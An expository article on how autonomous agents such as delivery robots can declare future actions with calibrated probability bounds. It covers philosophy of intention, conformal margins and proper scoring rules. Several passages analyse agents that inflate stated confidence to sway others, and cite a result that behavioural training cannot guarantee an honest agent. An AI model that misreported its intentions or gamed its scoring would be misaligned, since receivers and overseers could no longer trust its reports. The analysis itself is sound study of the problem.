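# Calibrated declarations of future action between autonomous agents

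## What it means for an agent to declare its future action

An intent declaration is a message in which an agent states its future action, with bounds on the action and a probability that it will stay within them. Agents that share a road, an airspace or a warehouse floor can use these messages to plan around one another. Without them, each agent has to guess the others' next move from how they are moving now. Airliners, drones and road vehicles already exchange messages of roughly this kind, and researchers have begun to test whether software agents built on language models do what they announce. Much of the theory is older than these machines and comes from philosophers who asked what it means to state an intention, weather forecasters who needed to check stated probabilities, and economists who studied speakers with something to gain.

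### The parts of a declaration

Take a delivery robot rolling along a pavement towards a junction with a traffic light. A self-driving van is waiting to turn across the robot's path. The robot broadcasts: "I will cross this junction between 40 and 50 seconds from now, with 90% probability, if the light stays green." The message has these parts:

- The robot is the declarer. The van is a receiver, and so is any other agent that plans around the announcement, such as a second robot coming up behind.
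- The intent envelope is the set of actions, places or times within which the declarer says its behaviour will fall. Here it is this junction and a window ten seconds wide. The wording has to settle which event counts, because "cross between 40 and 50" could mean that the robot enters the junction in that window or that it has also left by the end of it. Below, *T* is the moment the robot enters and the envelope *E* is the window from 40 to 50 seconds.
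- The coverage level is the stated probability, 90%. The other 10% takes in everything else: arriving early, arriving late, never arriving.
- The lead time is the interval between the declaration and the action, here 40 to 50 seconds. A longer lead time gives the van more room to replan, and it gives the world more time to interfere with the robot.
- The expiry is the moment after which receivers should stop relying on the message. It need not wait for the window to close. A robot might declare "valid for 15 seconds unless I repeat it", which protects the van if the robot replans and its radio then fails.
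- The condition is "if the light stays green".

With the condition added, the 90% is the probability that the robot crosses in the window given a green light. Suppose the robot also estimates a 70% chance that the light stays green, and never crosses on red. The unconditional probability of a crossing in the window is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so a van that ignores the condition and relies on the 90% will plan badly. If the light turns red, the declaration is void, like a bet on a cancelled match. A robot could therefore escape every test by adding a condition it controls, such as "if I don't find a better route". A useful condition is one that receivers can check and the declarer cannot bring about.

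### Reporting, predicting, intending and promising

Shorten the message to "I will cross at 45 seconds" and the sentence can do four different jobs. It can report a present state: the robot's planner now holds a route that enters the junction at second 45. Anyone with access to the planner could check that on the spot, and it stays true if a wheel falls off a moment later. Used as a prediction, the sentence is an estimate of what will happen, the same kind of estimate that software behind a roadside camera could produce. It can also express an intention, meaning that the robot has settled on crossing and will steer towards doing so. Or it can be a promise, which gives the van a claim on the robot. A robot that merely intended to cross may drop the plan for a better one without wronging anybody, while a robot that promised needs the van to let it off. (The classes of cooperative driving, which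 come up with road vehicles, draw a similar line between sharing status and sharing intent.)

Attaching a probability to a promise makes it ambiguous. "I promise to cross in that window, with 90% probability" might mean that the robot promises to try to cross then and predicts a 90% chance of success. It might also mean that the robot promises to hit its windows nine times in ten over a year of crossings. A receiver needs to know which meaning is intended before it can hold the robot to the promise.

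The same sentence can express an intention or a prediction. In *Intention*, the starting point for much later philosophy of action, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes the two by the justification the speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". If the speaker says this because they have failed every other exam in the class, they are relying on evidence, and the sentence is a prediction. If they say it because they want to annoy their parents, they have a reason for failing, and the sentence expresses an intention. The same test applies to the robot's sentence. "Robots at my speed and distance take 45 seconds" is evidence, whereas "I have a parcel for the far side" is a reason for crossing.

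Speaks adds that "Because I always do what I want", offered as a justification for an intention, counts as evidence only if the speaker already intends the act. Similarly, a robot's log may show that 90% of its planned crossings went to plan, but this is evidence about the next crossing only because the robot plans that one too.

Anscombe noted that an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker does not carry the intention out. Her best-known illustration, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, concerns the second case. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote down butter when the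 man bought margarine, the detective should correct the notes.

An intent declaration expresses both an intention and a prediction. The envelope states what the robot is going to do, and the coverage level estimates how often it will succeed. When the robot arrives at second 58, someone has to find out whether the fault lies in its estimates or its driving. Anscombe's rule allows for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) reports her rule that when an agent fails to do what it intends, and no mistaken belief about the means or possibilities explains the failure, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance".

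*The Content of Practical Knowledge* (Chen, 2021) discusses an example of a mistaken belief. An army doctor orders a soldier to clench his teeth, and the soldier takes them out, hands them over and tells the doctor to clench them. The soldier could neither obey nor disobey because the doctor had wrongly assumed his teeth were real. Similarly, if a robot declares that it will cross a junction that roadworks have closed, its map is wrong, and the remedy is a better map. If the map is correct and the path is clear, but the motor controller lets the robot move too slowly to arrive in the declared time window, the robot has made a mistake of performance. An arrival log would show no entry in the window in either case, so distinguishing them requires a record of what the robot's model contained when it made the declaration.

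A robot can also revise its declaration, like the shopper who alters his list. If it is running late, it may broadcast at second 49 that it will now cross between seconds 55 and 65. The van can use the warning, but the original declaration still failed.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to do A, but I might not do it" sounds odd, which suggests that intention does involve this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases against this view: a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies who does not know whether he is succeeding, and a forgetful person who intends to post the bills on the way to work but doubts that it will happen. One possible resolution is that belief comes in degrees, so that forming an intention makes an agent more confident that it will act, but not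 certain. An intent declaration follows this approach by pairing a plan with a probability, so a robot can say without oddity that it plans to cross and is 60% confident that it will.

The agent still needs a basis for the 60%. Anscombe held that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves. Grice objected that forming beliefs about one's own future without enough prior evidence would be "licensed wishful thinking". He held that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and premises about their abilities. Whatever the truth about people, Grice's account is the better guide for building a robot, because a robot can read its plan directly but needs a track record to estimate how often such plans succeed.

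### Honesty, fidelity, calibration and sharpness

Four properties of a declaration are easy to confuse. Honesty is how well the declaration matches what the declarer believed or planned when making it. Fidelity is how well it matches what the declarer later does. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many declarations. Sharpness is how narrow the envelope is. "Belief" here means the probability that the robot's internal model assigns, and does not imply that the robot has a mind.

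Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a formal definition. They keep two models apart: *M\**, which describes how the environment really works, and *M^A*, which describes how the agent takes it to work. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if no other value is more probable by the agent's own lights:

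$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y},$$

where *o* is what the agent observes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen err and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest and wrong. Another referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. That referee is honest too, with a bad model.

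This definition covers best guesses, and Friedl and colleagues say that it has to change when the question asks for a probability. The van shows why. A robot that gives itself a 51% chance of making the window could honestly say "I will cross then", and so could a robot at 99%. For a declaration with coverage level *c* and a condition *g*, the natural adaptation is that the declarer is honest if

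$$c = \Pr_{M^A}(T \in E \mid o, g).$$

An honest forecast can still mislead others about the robot's plan. Suppose the robot plans to cross at second 30 but expects a crowd to delay it until about second 45. "Between 40 and 50 seconds, 90%" is an honest forecast, but if the van takes it as the robot's intention and the crowd clears, the robot will arrive ten seconds before the van expects it. A fully honest declaration states a probability that matches the robot's model and an action that matches its plan.

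A single declaration is enough to check fidelity, since *T* either fell inside *E* or did not. Checking calibration requires many declarations. If a robot makes 200 declarations at 90% confidence, about 180 should prove correct. Even a perfectly calibrated robot misses one window in ten at that confidence, so a single miss is little evidence against it. Sharpness is the width of the window, which anyone can read from the message without knowing the outcome.

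*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) makes similar distinctions for weather forecasts, separating consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's judgment), quality (the forecast matches the observations) and value (the forecast benefits its users). Consistency corresponds to honesty, calibration is one part of quality, and sharpness contributes to value. Fidelity is harder to match to one of these, because forecasters don't carry out the events they predict.

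An agent's declarations can have some of the four properties and lack others. Consider a robot whose model leaves out pedestrians. It honestly declares a 90% chance of crossing within the window, because that is the probability its model gives, but only 130 of its 200 crossings (65%) fall inside the window. The robot is overconfident and needs a better model or wider windows.

Suppose a robot's model gives it only a 60% chance of making each window, but the robot announces 90% to keep the van waiting. If the model underestimates its chances and the robot makes 180 of its 200 windows, its announcements are perfectly calibrated even though every one was a lie. The lie could also come true because the van's waiting clears the robot's path. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, but the proof assumes that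 the answer does not alter the environment it describes, which is false when an announcement makes a van wait.

A third robot declares a 99% probability that it will cross at some point in the next ten minutes, and it always does. It is honest and has excellent fidelity, but the van learns almost nothing about whether to turn now.

Finally, suppose a robot declares a crossing it intends to make, but its operator calls it back to the depot at second 25 and it never crosses. Anscombe allowed that an intention can be complete even if the agent is prevented from acting on it or changes its mind, and the declaration was honest when the robot made it. Whether it was also well calibrated depends on what the robot accounted for when it computed the 90%. If operators recall one trip in twenty, the robot should include that 5% in its 10% allowance for failure. A robot that ignores possible changes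 of plan when it computes its coverage level will be overconfident, even if it drives well.

Of the four properties, honesty is the hardest to check from outside, because it concerns the declarer's model and receivers see only messages and movements. Training does not easily solve this problem. Suppose a developer rewards a robot whenever a roadside camera confirms its declaration. The robot may learn to declare what it believes or what the camera will record, and the two habits look identical as long as the camera makes no errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Their theorem concerns agents that assert single answers, so it does not automatically extend to stated probabilities, though the obstacle looks much the same.

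### Why receivers want to be told

The van can often tell what the robot intends by watching an action already under way. As Speaks says in discussing Anscombe, people can usually see what someone is doing, and what someone is doing is usually what they intend. Watching works much less well for an action 40 seconds ahead. A robot that will cross the road and one that will turn left along the kerb may look exactly alike 40 seconds beforehand.

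The robot has information that the van lacks. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, a variable can be observable for one agent and latent (hidden) for another. The robot's destination, its battery level, and the speed limit that its operator lowered this morning are examples. Two agents with the same data can also differ in what they infer from it. For example, a drone may infer the shapes of nearby objects from laser readings that a person watching the same feed cannot interpret.

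An agent's self-knowledge also has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe compared an agent's knowledge of its own action to that of someone who directs a building project only by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports from it. If all goes well, the director knows what is being built. The robot likewise knows its plan best, but a camera that has recorded thousands of robots at this junction may provide a better estimate of how often they get stuck behind a pushchair. The van should therefore rely on the robot for the plan but check the robot's stated probability against the camera's records.

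The robot also gets across sooner if the van waits, so it has a motive to announce 95% when its model gives 70%. If it exaggerates consistently, receivers can learn to correct for it. When the robot's "90%" announcements have come true 65% of the time for months, the van can read "90%" as 65%. This correction fails if the robot inflates its figures only when a van is waiting and reports accurately the rest of the time, because its overall record will look fairly accurate. If the robot also loses nothing by sending the message and isn't bound by it, the message is what economists call cheap talk, and the van has to judge it partly by what the robot stands to gain.

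## How an agent puts bounds around its own plan

A planner usually produces a path, which is a list of positions with a time for each, but no range around those values. Suppose the path puts the robot at the edge of the junction at second 45. To turn this into "between 40 and 50 seconds, with 90% probability", the robot needs an estimate of how far its movements tend to stray from its plans. It picks a margin that covers the deviation 90% of the time, adds it on both sides of the planned value and broadcasts the resulting range.

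Straying has several sources:

- Control error: the planner asks for 1 metre per second and the motors deliver 0.95.
- Sensing error: the robot places itself 45 metres from the junction when it is 46 metres away.
- Outside disturbance, such as wind or wet leaves.
- Other agents' responses: the van creeps forward and the robot brakes.
- The robot's own undecided choices: the planner may not have settled yet whether to cross or to turn left along the kerb.

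An engineer can measure control error, sensing error and most disturbances on an empty test track. Other agents' responses are harder to measure because they depend on what the robot does and announces. An undecided choice is not an error, and a wider margin is a poor way to express it.

### Propagating a model of the errors

One way to find the margin is to write down how large each error can be and follow the errors forward along the path. Let *e_k* be the gap between planned and actual position after *k* seconds. Suppose each second adds at most *w* metres of new error, and the controller leaves a fraction γ of the old gap uncorrected. Then the gap after *K* seconds satisfies

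$$|e_K| \le \gamma^K |e_0| + w\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the robot is 45 metres away, plans to travel at 1 metre per second, misjudges its starting position by up to 0.2 metres and picks up at most 0.1 metres of error per second. If its controller removes a tenth of the gap every second (γ = 0.9), the bound levels off at about 1 metre, and the robot will arrive between seconds 44 and 46. Without any correction (γ = 1), the bound becomes |*e*₀| + *Kw*, so the robot could arrive anywhere from about second 41 to second 50. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) derives a bound of this form for a robot's own tracking error, using data to estimate the size of the new error.

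To calculate a 90% window, the robot needs a probability distribution, because a worst-case bound doesn't include a probability. If each second's error is independent of the others, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the variances add. After 45 uncorrected seconds, the standard deviation is 0.3 × √45, or about 2 metres. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, which gives 3.3 metres either way and a window from about second 42 to second 48.

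*Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) takes a similar approach, computing safety buffers from known distributions of sensing and control error. Drone operators size their buffers from a similar sum, the total system error. In *ColNav*, Sudha, Hatledal and Coates (2026) draw tubes through space and time around the robot and around the objects it must avoid, using either hard limits or normal distributions. When the prediction model was wrong, their robot still reached its goal in every run, compared with 65% of runs for the best alternative.

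The weak point is the error model. Suppose a low battery slows the robot by 0.3 metres per second. These errors are not independent, so they don't partly cancel, and after 45 seconds the robot is 13.5 metres behind, far outside a margin of 3.3 metres.

### Ranking past errors

The robot can also set its margin from its past record instead of a model. This is called conformal prediction, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published a book on it in 2005. In the "split" version, the designers calibrate the margin on past data that they did not use to build the planner.

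Suppose the robot has 99 past crossings on file, each with a planned and an actual entry time. The score of a crossing is the absolute difference in seconds. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For *n* scores and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the score at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 4.7 seconds, the window runs from 40.3 to 49.7, and the robot rounds it outwards to 40 and 50.

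*Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on navigation for a robot that balances on a ball, explains why this works. If nothing distinguishes the coming crossing from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. There is therefore a 90% probability that its rank is 90 or lower, which puts it within the margin. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve, and it doesn't require a model of the motors.

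The robot needs at least 9 past crossings for a 90% window, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%, because the rank cannot exceed *n*. With fewer, *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the margin to infinity. A crossing that never took place also has an infinite score. If operators called the robot back on 5 of the 99 trips, the 90th smallest score is still finite, but if they called it back on 10, that score is infinite and the robot has no 90% window to declare.

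The 90% is an average over the sets of 99 crossings that the robot might have had on file. A robot whose recorded errors happen to be small gets a margin that is too narrow. With 99 crossings, the true coverage is below about 85% roughly one time in twenty. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) guards against this by setting the margin from a higher-ranked error. With 300 recorded missions, it uses the 278th smallest error instead of the 271st, which the ordinary rule would use, and this gives 90% confidence that coverage is at least 90%.

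The guarantee also averages over situations. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) calibrate a robot's own paths this way in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, and point out that their guarantee does not hold for each task separately. A robot that stays within its bounds on 90% of runs overall might do so on 97% of runs on dry days and 60% on wet ones.

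The ranking argument assumes that the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging process have this property. A worn tyre breaks the assumption, and so can the declaration itself. Suppose the robot made its 99 crossings without announcing a window, and vans crept forward and forced it to brake. Once it starts announcing one, the vans hold back and the robot arrives early. If it then recalibrates and announces a narrower window, the vans may change their behaviour again.

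*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Some planners assume the problem does not arise. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025), for example, explicitly assumes that obstacles do not react to the robot. This assumption is awkward for intent declarations, because a robot sends them so that receivers will react.

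### One instant or the whole path

An arrival time is a single number and needs a single margin. But the robot might declare where it will be at each of the next ten seconds, with a region for every second and 95% coverage for each region. The chance that it stays inside all ten can be lower than 95%. If the misses are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nothing is known about how the misses relate, the union bound says that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. That sum is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so whole-path coverage could be as low as 50%. It could also be as high as 95%, if on every trip the robot misses either all ten regions or none.

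Which figure matters depends on what the receiver plans to do. A second robot that will cross the path at one known instant needs the coverage for that instant, while a van that plans to drive alongside for ten seconds needs the coverage for the whole path. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) gives a similar example from computing, where engineers planning maintenance need a band for processor load that holds over all 24 hours at once. If a declaration gives "95%" without specifying which kind of coverage it means, the whole-path coverage is uncertain by up to 45 percentage points in the ten-step case.

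To guarantee 95% for the whole path, the robot can use the union bound to split the 5% miss rate equally across the ten steps, allowing each 0.5%. This makes every region wider and, by the ranking rule, requires at least 199 past trips. The regions are also wider than necessary, because a robot that is late at second 41 is probably late at second 42 as well, and the union bound counts these as separate failures. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the resulting bounds as potentially "overly conservative".

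A better way is to score each past trip by its largest gap at any step and rank the scores. A trip stays inside the tube at every step exactly when its largest gap is within the margin, so a margin that covers the largest gap 95% of the time also covers the whole path 95% of the time. Nineteen past trips are enough to set this margin. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds a tube like this around a vehicle's own predicted motion.

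Errors usually grow along the path, so when the robot takes the largest gap, the last few steps set the margin for every step, and the tube is far too wide at the start. The robot can avoid this by dividing each gap by the typical gap at that step before taking the largest. If typical gaps grow from 0.1 metres at the first step to 1 metre at the tenth, and the ranking gives a multiplier of 2.2, the margin is 0.22 metres at the first step and 2.2 metres at the tenth. *Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Dynamic Uncontrollable Agents with Statistical Safety Guarantees* (2025) scales regions around other agents in a similar way. It splits its calibration data in two, because scales fitted to the same trips that the robot later ranks would make those trips look more predictable than the next one.

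### Plans with alternatives

Suppose the robot has not decided whether to go straight across or turn left. In 45 seconds it will be either at the crossing or 8 metres to the left along the kerb, and it estimates a 60% chance of crossing. Its average position is 3.2 metres to the left, where neither plan would put it. If each plan has an error of a metre either way, a single interval that covers both is 10 metres wide, but neither plan would put the robot in the middle 6 metres. Two separate intervals cover both plans with a total of 4 metres. The robot also cannot give a 90% window for when it will cross, because there is only a 60% chance that it will cross at all.

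It can declare weighted branches instead:

- Straight on, weight 0.6. If the robot takes this branch, it enters the junction between seconds 40 and 50 with 90% probability.
- Left, weight 0.4. If the robot takes this branch, it stays on the pavement and is past the corner by second 50 with 95% probability.

The probability that the robot does one of the things it declared is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92. The van can also calculate the probability that the robot will enter the junction within the window, 0.54, which it needs to decide whether to turn.

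In *AID* (Lew, Cao and colleagues, 2025), simulated robots survey an area together, and each tells the others where it intends to go so that they can look elsewhere. A robot generates five candidate paths and follows the most informative one, but it shares its intent without branches, as a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to planned positions. If the candidates fork, the peak can fall between the forks. This probably matters little for dividing up territory. The method planned about four times faster than the planners it learned from, and in its best case reduced uncertainty about the area by 17% more. Lew and colleagues did not measure how often the robots stayed inside the distributions they shared, which would matter for a van deciding whether to turn.

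Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, do use branches, but for a human's intentions rather than the robot's own. They note that a single plan becomes overly cautious when it has to suit everything a person might do. Their robot keeps every intent whose confidence score passes a threshold and makes a plan for each. If the plans differ, it asks the person for clarification. Where several intents lead to the same action, it adds their scores together. A declarer could likewise merge branches that make no difference to the van.

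Lidard and colleagues also treat the raw confidence scores as uncalibrated until tested on past interactions, and the weights a robot assigns to the branches of its own plan need the same test.

The margin for each branch should come from that branch's own history. Suppose 60 of 99 past trips went straight and 39 turned left. For trips straight ahead, the 90% margin is the 55th smallest of the 60 scores, and for left turns it is the 36th smallest of the 39. Statisticians call this grouped version Mondrian conformal prediction. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies it to perception errors, which grow as the formation nears the edge of a robot's field of view, so a single margin for all positions fits badly. Likewise, a robot that declares what it will do "if the light stays green" should calibrate only on crossings where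 the light stayed green. Each branch needs at least nine past trips to have a finite 90% margin.

### Coverage and width in robotics experiments

Several recent simulation studies have built bounds of this kind and checked how often they hold. They differ in whose behaviour the bounds describe.

| Experiment | Whose behaviour | Target | Measured coverage | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natraj and colleagues, car and quadrotor | The robot's own | 30% to 90% | Above target at every level | Not reported |
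| Cherenson and Panagou, light-lift drones | The team's own | 90% | 99.93% | 0.159 newtons |
| Cherenson and Panagou, heavy-lift drones | The team's own | 90% | 96.11% | 1.481 newtons |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, car and pedestrian | The pedestrian's | 90% | At target | About 0.78 simulation units |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, quadcopters | Other quadcopters' | 90% | Above 90% | About 1 metre |
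| Binny and Dixit, two agents | Mainly the other agent's | 85% | 87.65% | Not reported |
| Binny and Dixit, three agents | Mainly the other agents' | 90% | 88.97% | Not reported |

Natraj and colleagues studied the closest case to the junction robot, although they tested robots one at a time. They gave a simulated car a planner that overestimated its speed, and a quadrotor a learned model that did not account for the random disturbances it would meet. For each of 100 practice problems, they ran ten plans and recorded the largest gap between plan and execution at any moment. With margins set for 90% coverage, every plan the quadrotor's planner returned succeeded, compared with about 55% without margins. The planner found a route less often when the margins were wider.

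Some of the excess coverage arises because the scoring uses the worst of ten plans, while the robot will execute only one. This errs on the safe side for collision avoidance, but in a declaration it would be a calibration error, because a receiver told "30%" would expect the robot to miss far more often than it does.

Cherenson and Panagou calibrated margins for whole teams. In one case, six drones share a load of about 21 newtons, and the margin covers the gap between the force a drone commands and the force it delivers. Each mission's score is the largest gap for any drone of a given type at any moment, so the coverage applies to all drones of that type together, throughout the mission. In another case, ground robots and drones keep formation among obstacles. Coverage fell below 90% when the researchers ignored how new margins change the robots' movements. For the drones, it also fell below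 90% when each robot calibrated without allowing for its teammates' changes.

These margins are internal to the controllers and are in units of force and acceleration. To announce a place or a time, a robot would still have to propagate them along its path.

The experiments on other agents' behaviour show that a single calibration can go badly wrong once agents react to one another. Binny and Dixit compared calibrating once with recalibrating over several rounds on the same total amount of data. With two agents, the single calibration missed 0.3% of the time when 15% was allowed, and its margins were so wide that the robot took long detours and sometimes got stuck. With three agents, all using margins, it missed 40.4% of the time when 10% was allowed. Recalibrating reduced this to 11.03%, still slightly too high, and also retraining the predictor in each round reduced it to 7.1%. More rounds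 do not always stabilise the margins, which began to change again when they ran the three-agent case for longer without retraining.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the margin more cautiously. In their car and pedestrian case, a margin calibrated once, at about 0.54, was too narrow, and coverage fell almost to zero. Their method starts with a margin that is certainly wide enough and shrinks it in steps, each time leaving room for the others' reaction to the change. In the quadcopter case, the margin started at 8 metres, although the first round of data suggested that 1.31 metres would be enough. They assumed that each metre taken off the margin could shift the other quadcopters' movements by up to 0.6 metres, so the next margin *r* had to satisfy *r* ≥ 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − *r*), which gives a minimum of 3.82 metres. After five rounds, the margin was down to 1.02 metres.

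The quadcopters are a mild test, because their training had already taught them to avoid collisions and none of the methods caused one. The pedestrian case is the more telling of the two. The junction robot could narrow its announced window in the same gradual way, provided it had some estimate of how strongly vans respond. (Methods that keep adjusting the margin during operation come up with changes of plan.)

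## How to score declared bounds against what the agent did

Anyone with a record of a robot's declarations and its crossings can grade one against the other. Assume for now that declaring has no effect on the action, so the robot enters the junction when it would have entered anyway. (A robot that can steer towards a good grade raises further problems, which come up later.)

The simplest score is coverage, the share of crossings that fell inside the declared envelope. A robot can hit a 95% coverage target exactly without telling the van anything useful. It can declare on 19 of every 20 trips that it will be somewhere on the map at some time, which is always true, and declare an empty set on the twentieth, which is always false. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, include a similar predictor among their baselines. It issues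 infinite and empty intervals in a fixed cycle regardless of the data, and they call the results "practically useless".

An empty set is easy to spot, but the same trick works with windows that look reasonable. Suppose the pavement is quiet on nine trips in ten, and the robot then enters within 2 seconds of its planned time, with every moment in that range equally likely. On the tenth trip the pavement is crowded, and the range is 20 seconds either way. Honest 90% windows, centred on the planned time, would be 3.6 seconds wide on quiet trips and 36 seconds wide on crowded ones, or 6.84 seconds on average. The robot could instead declare a 4-second window on quiet trips and a single instant on crowded ones. The first would always be right and the second always wrong, so the robot would still be right 90% of the time, with windows averaging only 3.6 seconds. Its declarations would be calibrated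 on average and nearly twice as sharp as the honest ones, but useless whenever the pavement is crowded.

### The interval score

To stop this, a grade has to charge for width and for misses on the same trip. The interval score does so, and forecasters have used versions of it since about 1970. For an envelope from *a* to *b*, a coverage level of 1 − α and an entry time *T*, the score is

$$(b-a) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(a-T,\;0,\;T-b),$$

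which is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses. Lower is better. At 90% coverage α is 0.1, so each second outside the window costs 20 points. If the robot enters at second 53, the envelope 40–50 scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, and the envelope 30–60 scores 30. If it enters at second 47, they score 10 and 30.

The factor 2/α determines which window is best. Moving the end of the window one second later adds 1 point on every trip and removes up to 20 points on trips where the robot arrives after the window. The robot should therefore keep moving the end later until only a 5% chance of a later arrival remains. The same reasoning applies to the start. The best window runs from the time by which the robot believes it has a 5% chance of having entered to the time by which it believes that chance is 95%. In general, these are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of its belief.

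This makes the interval score a proper scoring rule: an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves this for a wide class of scores. The honest robot with the quiet and crowded trips averages 7.2 points on the interval score, while the one that declares a single instant on crowded trips averages 23.6.

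Gneiting and Raftery found the same pattern in a simulation of a quantity that is harder to predict at some moments than at others. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts for each:

| How the interval was made | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true uncertainty at each moment | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
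| To minimise average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

An auditor who looked only at coverage and width would pick the last method, even though its intervals shrink to a single point when the quantity is hardest to predict.

Different windows can have the same 90% coverage, and the choice between them matters because robots are late more often than they are early. Suppose a robot never enters before second 40, and its delay after that is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 seconds. The shortest window with 90% coverage runs from second 40 to second 51.5. The window that leaves 5% on each side runs from about 40.3 to 55. The shorter window has an expected score of 21.5 and the longer one 19.9 (lower is better), so the agents have to agree beforehand that "90%" means 5% on each side.

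*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that no score can treat all honest 90% windows as equally good, and that none can reliably elicit the shortest one. To see why the first is impossible, suppose window A has a 90% chance of being right in any weather, while window B has a 95% chance on dry days and 85% on wet days. Under such a score, a robot that knows the weather must expect to do better with A, because B is not a 90% window on either kind of day. A robot that thinks rain is as likely as not gives both windows a 90% chance, so it must expect the same score from both. But its expected score is the average of the expected scores for dry and wet days, and A is better on both, so it must also expect A to do better, which is a contradiction.

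The margins described earlier, set by ranking past errors by size, have the same problem. They allow equal time before and after the planned moment, so if a robot tends to run late, most of its misses will be late. To do well on the interval score, it should rank early and late errors separately and allow a 5% miss rate for each.

The interval score also works only if the robot crosses, because a robot called back to the depot before crossing misses its window by an infinite amount. It is better to have the robot declare the probability that it will cross, to score that probability against whether it crosses, and to score the window only if it does.

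### Scores for choices and for whole distributions

Yes-or-no events and choices between actions need scores of their own. Take a robot that gives itself a 60% chance of going straight on and a 40% chance of turning left. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, adds up the squared gaps between the declared probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. If the robot goes straight, it scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and if it turns left, 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the action it took. Both are proper, so exaggeration raises the expected penalty:

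| Declared chance of going straight (true belief 60%) | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Infinite |

The Brier and log scores differ most for confident mistakes. A robot that rules out a left turn and then turns left gets an infinite log score, but its Brier score cannot exceed 2.

Whether the Brier score or the log score is better depends on how receivers use the probabilities. One van may turn if the chance of meeting the robot is below 30%, and a more cautious van only if it is below 1%. Gneiting and Raftery explain that every proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighting of such thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score puts far more weight near 0% and 100%. Where an error means a collision, receivers' thresholds are likely to be close to zero, which favours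 the log score. But under the log score, one confident mistake can outweigh a year of good declarations, so an operator might forbid declared probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

Rewarding the robot with whatever probability it gave to the action it took is improper, because the robot can expect a higher reward by exaggerating its confidence. If it believes it has a 60% chance of taking one of two actions, it expects a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for declaring 60% and 0.6 for declaring 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show the same effect in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the spread between the runs was too small, with typical errors 1.55 times as large. They multiplied the spread by different factors to find which gave the best score. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.62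 and 2.41. The best factor was 0.05 under a score that rewarded the probability density at the observed value, and 0.02 under one that rewarded the probability assigned close to that value. A forecaster trying to maximize either of these last two scores would claim near-certainty, even though the original forecasts were already overconfident.

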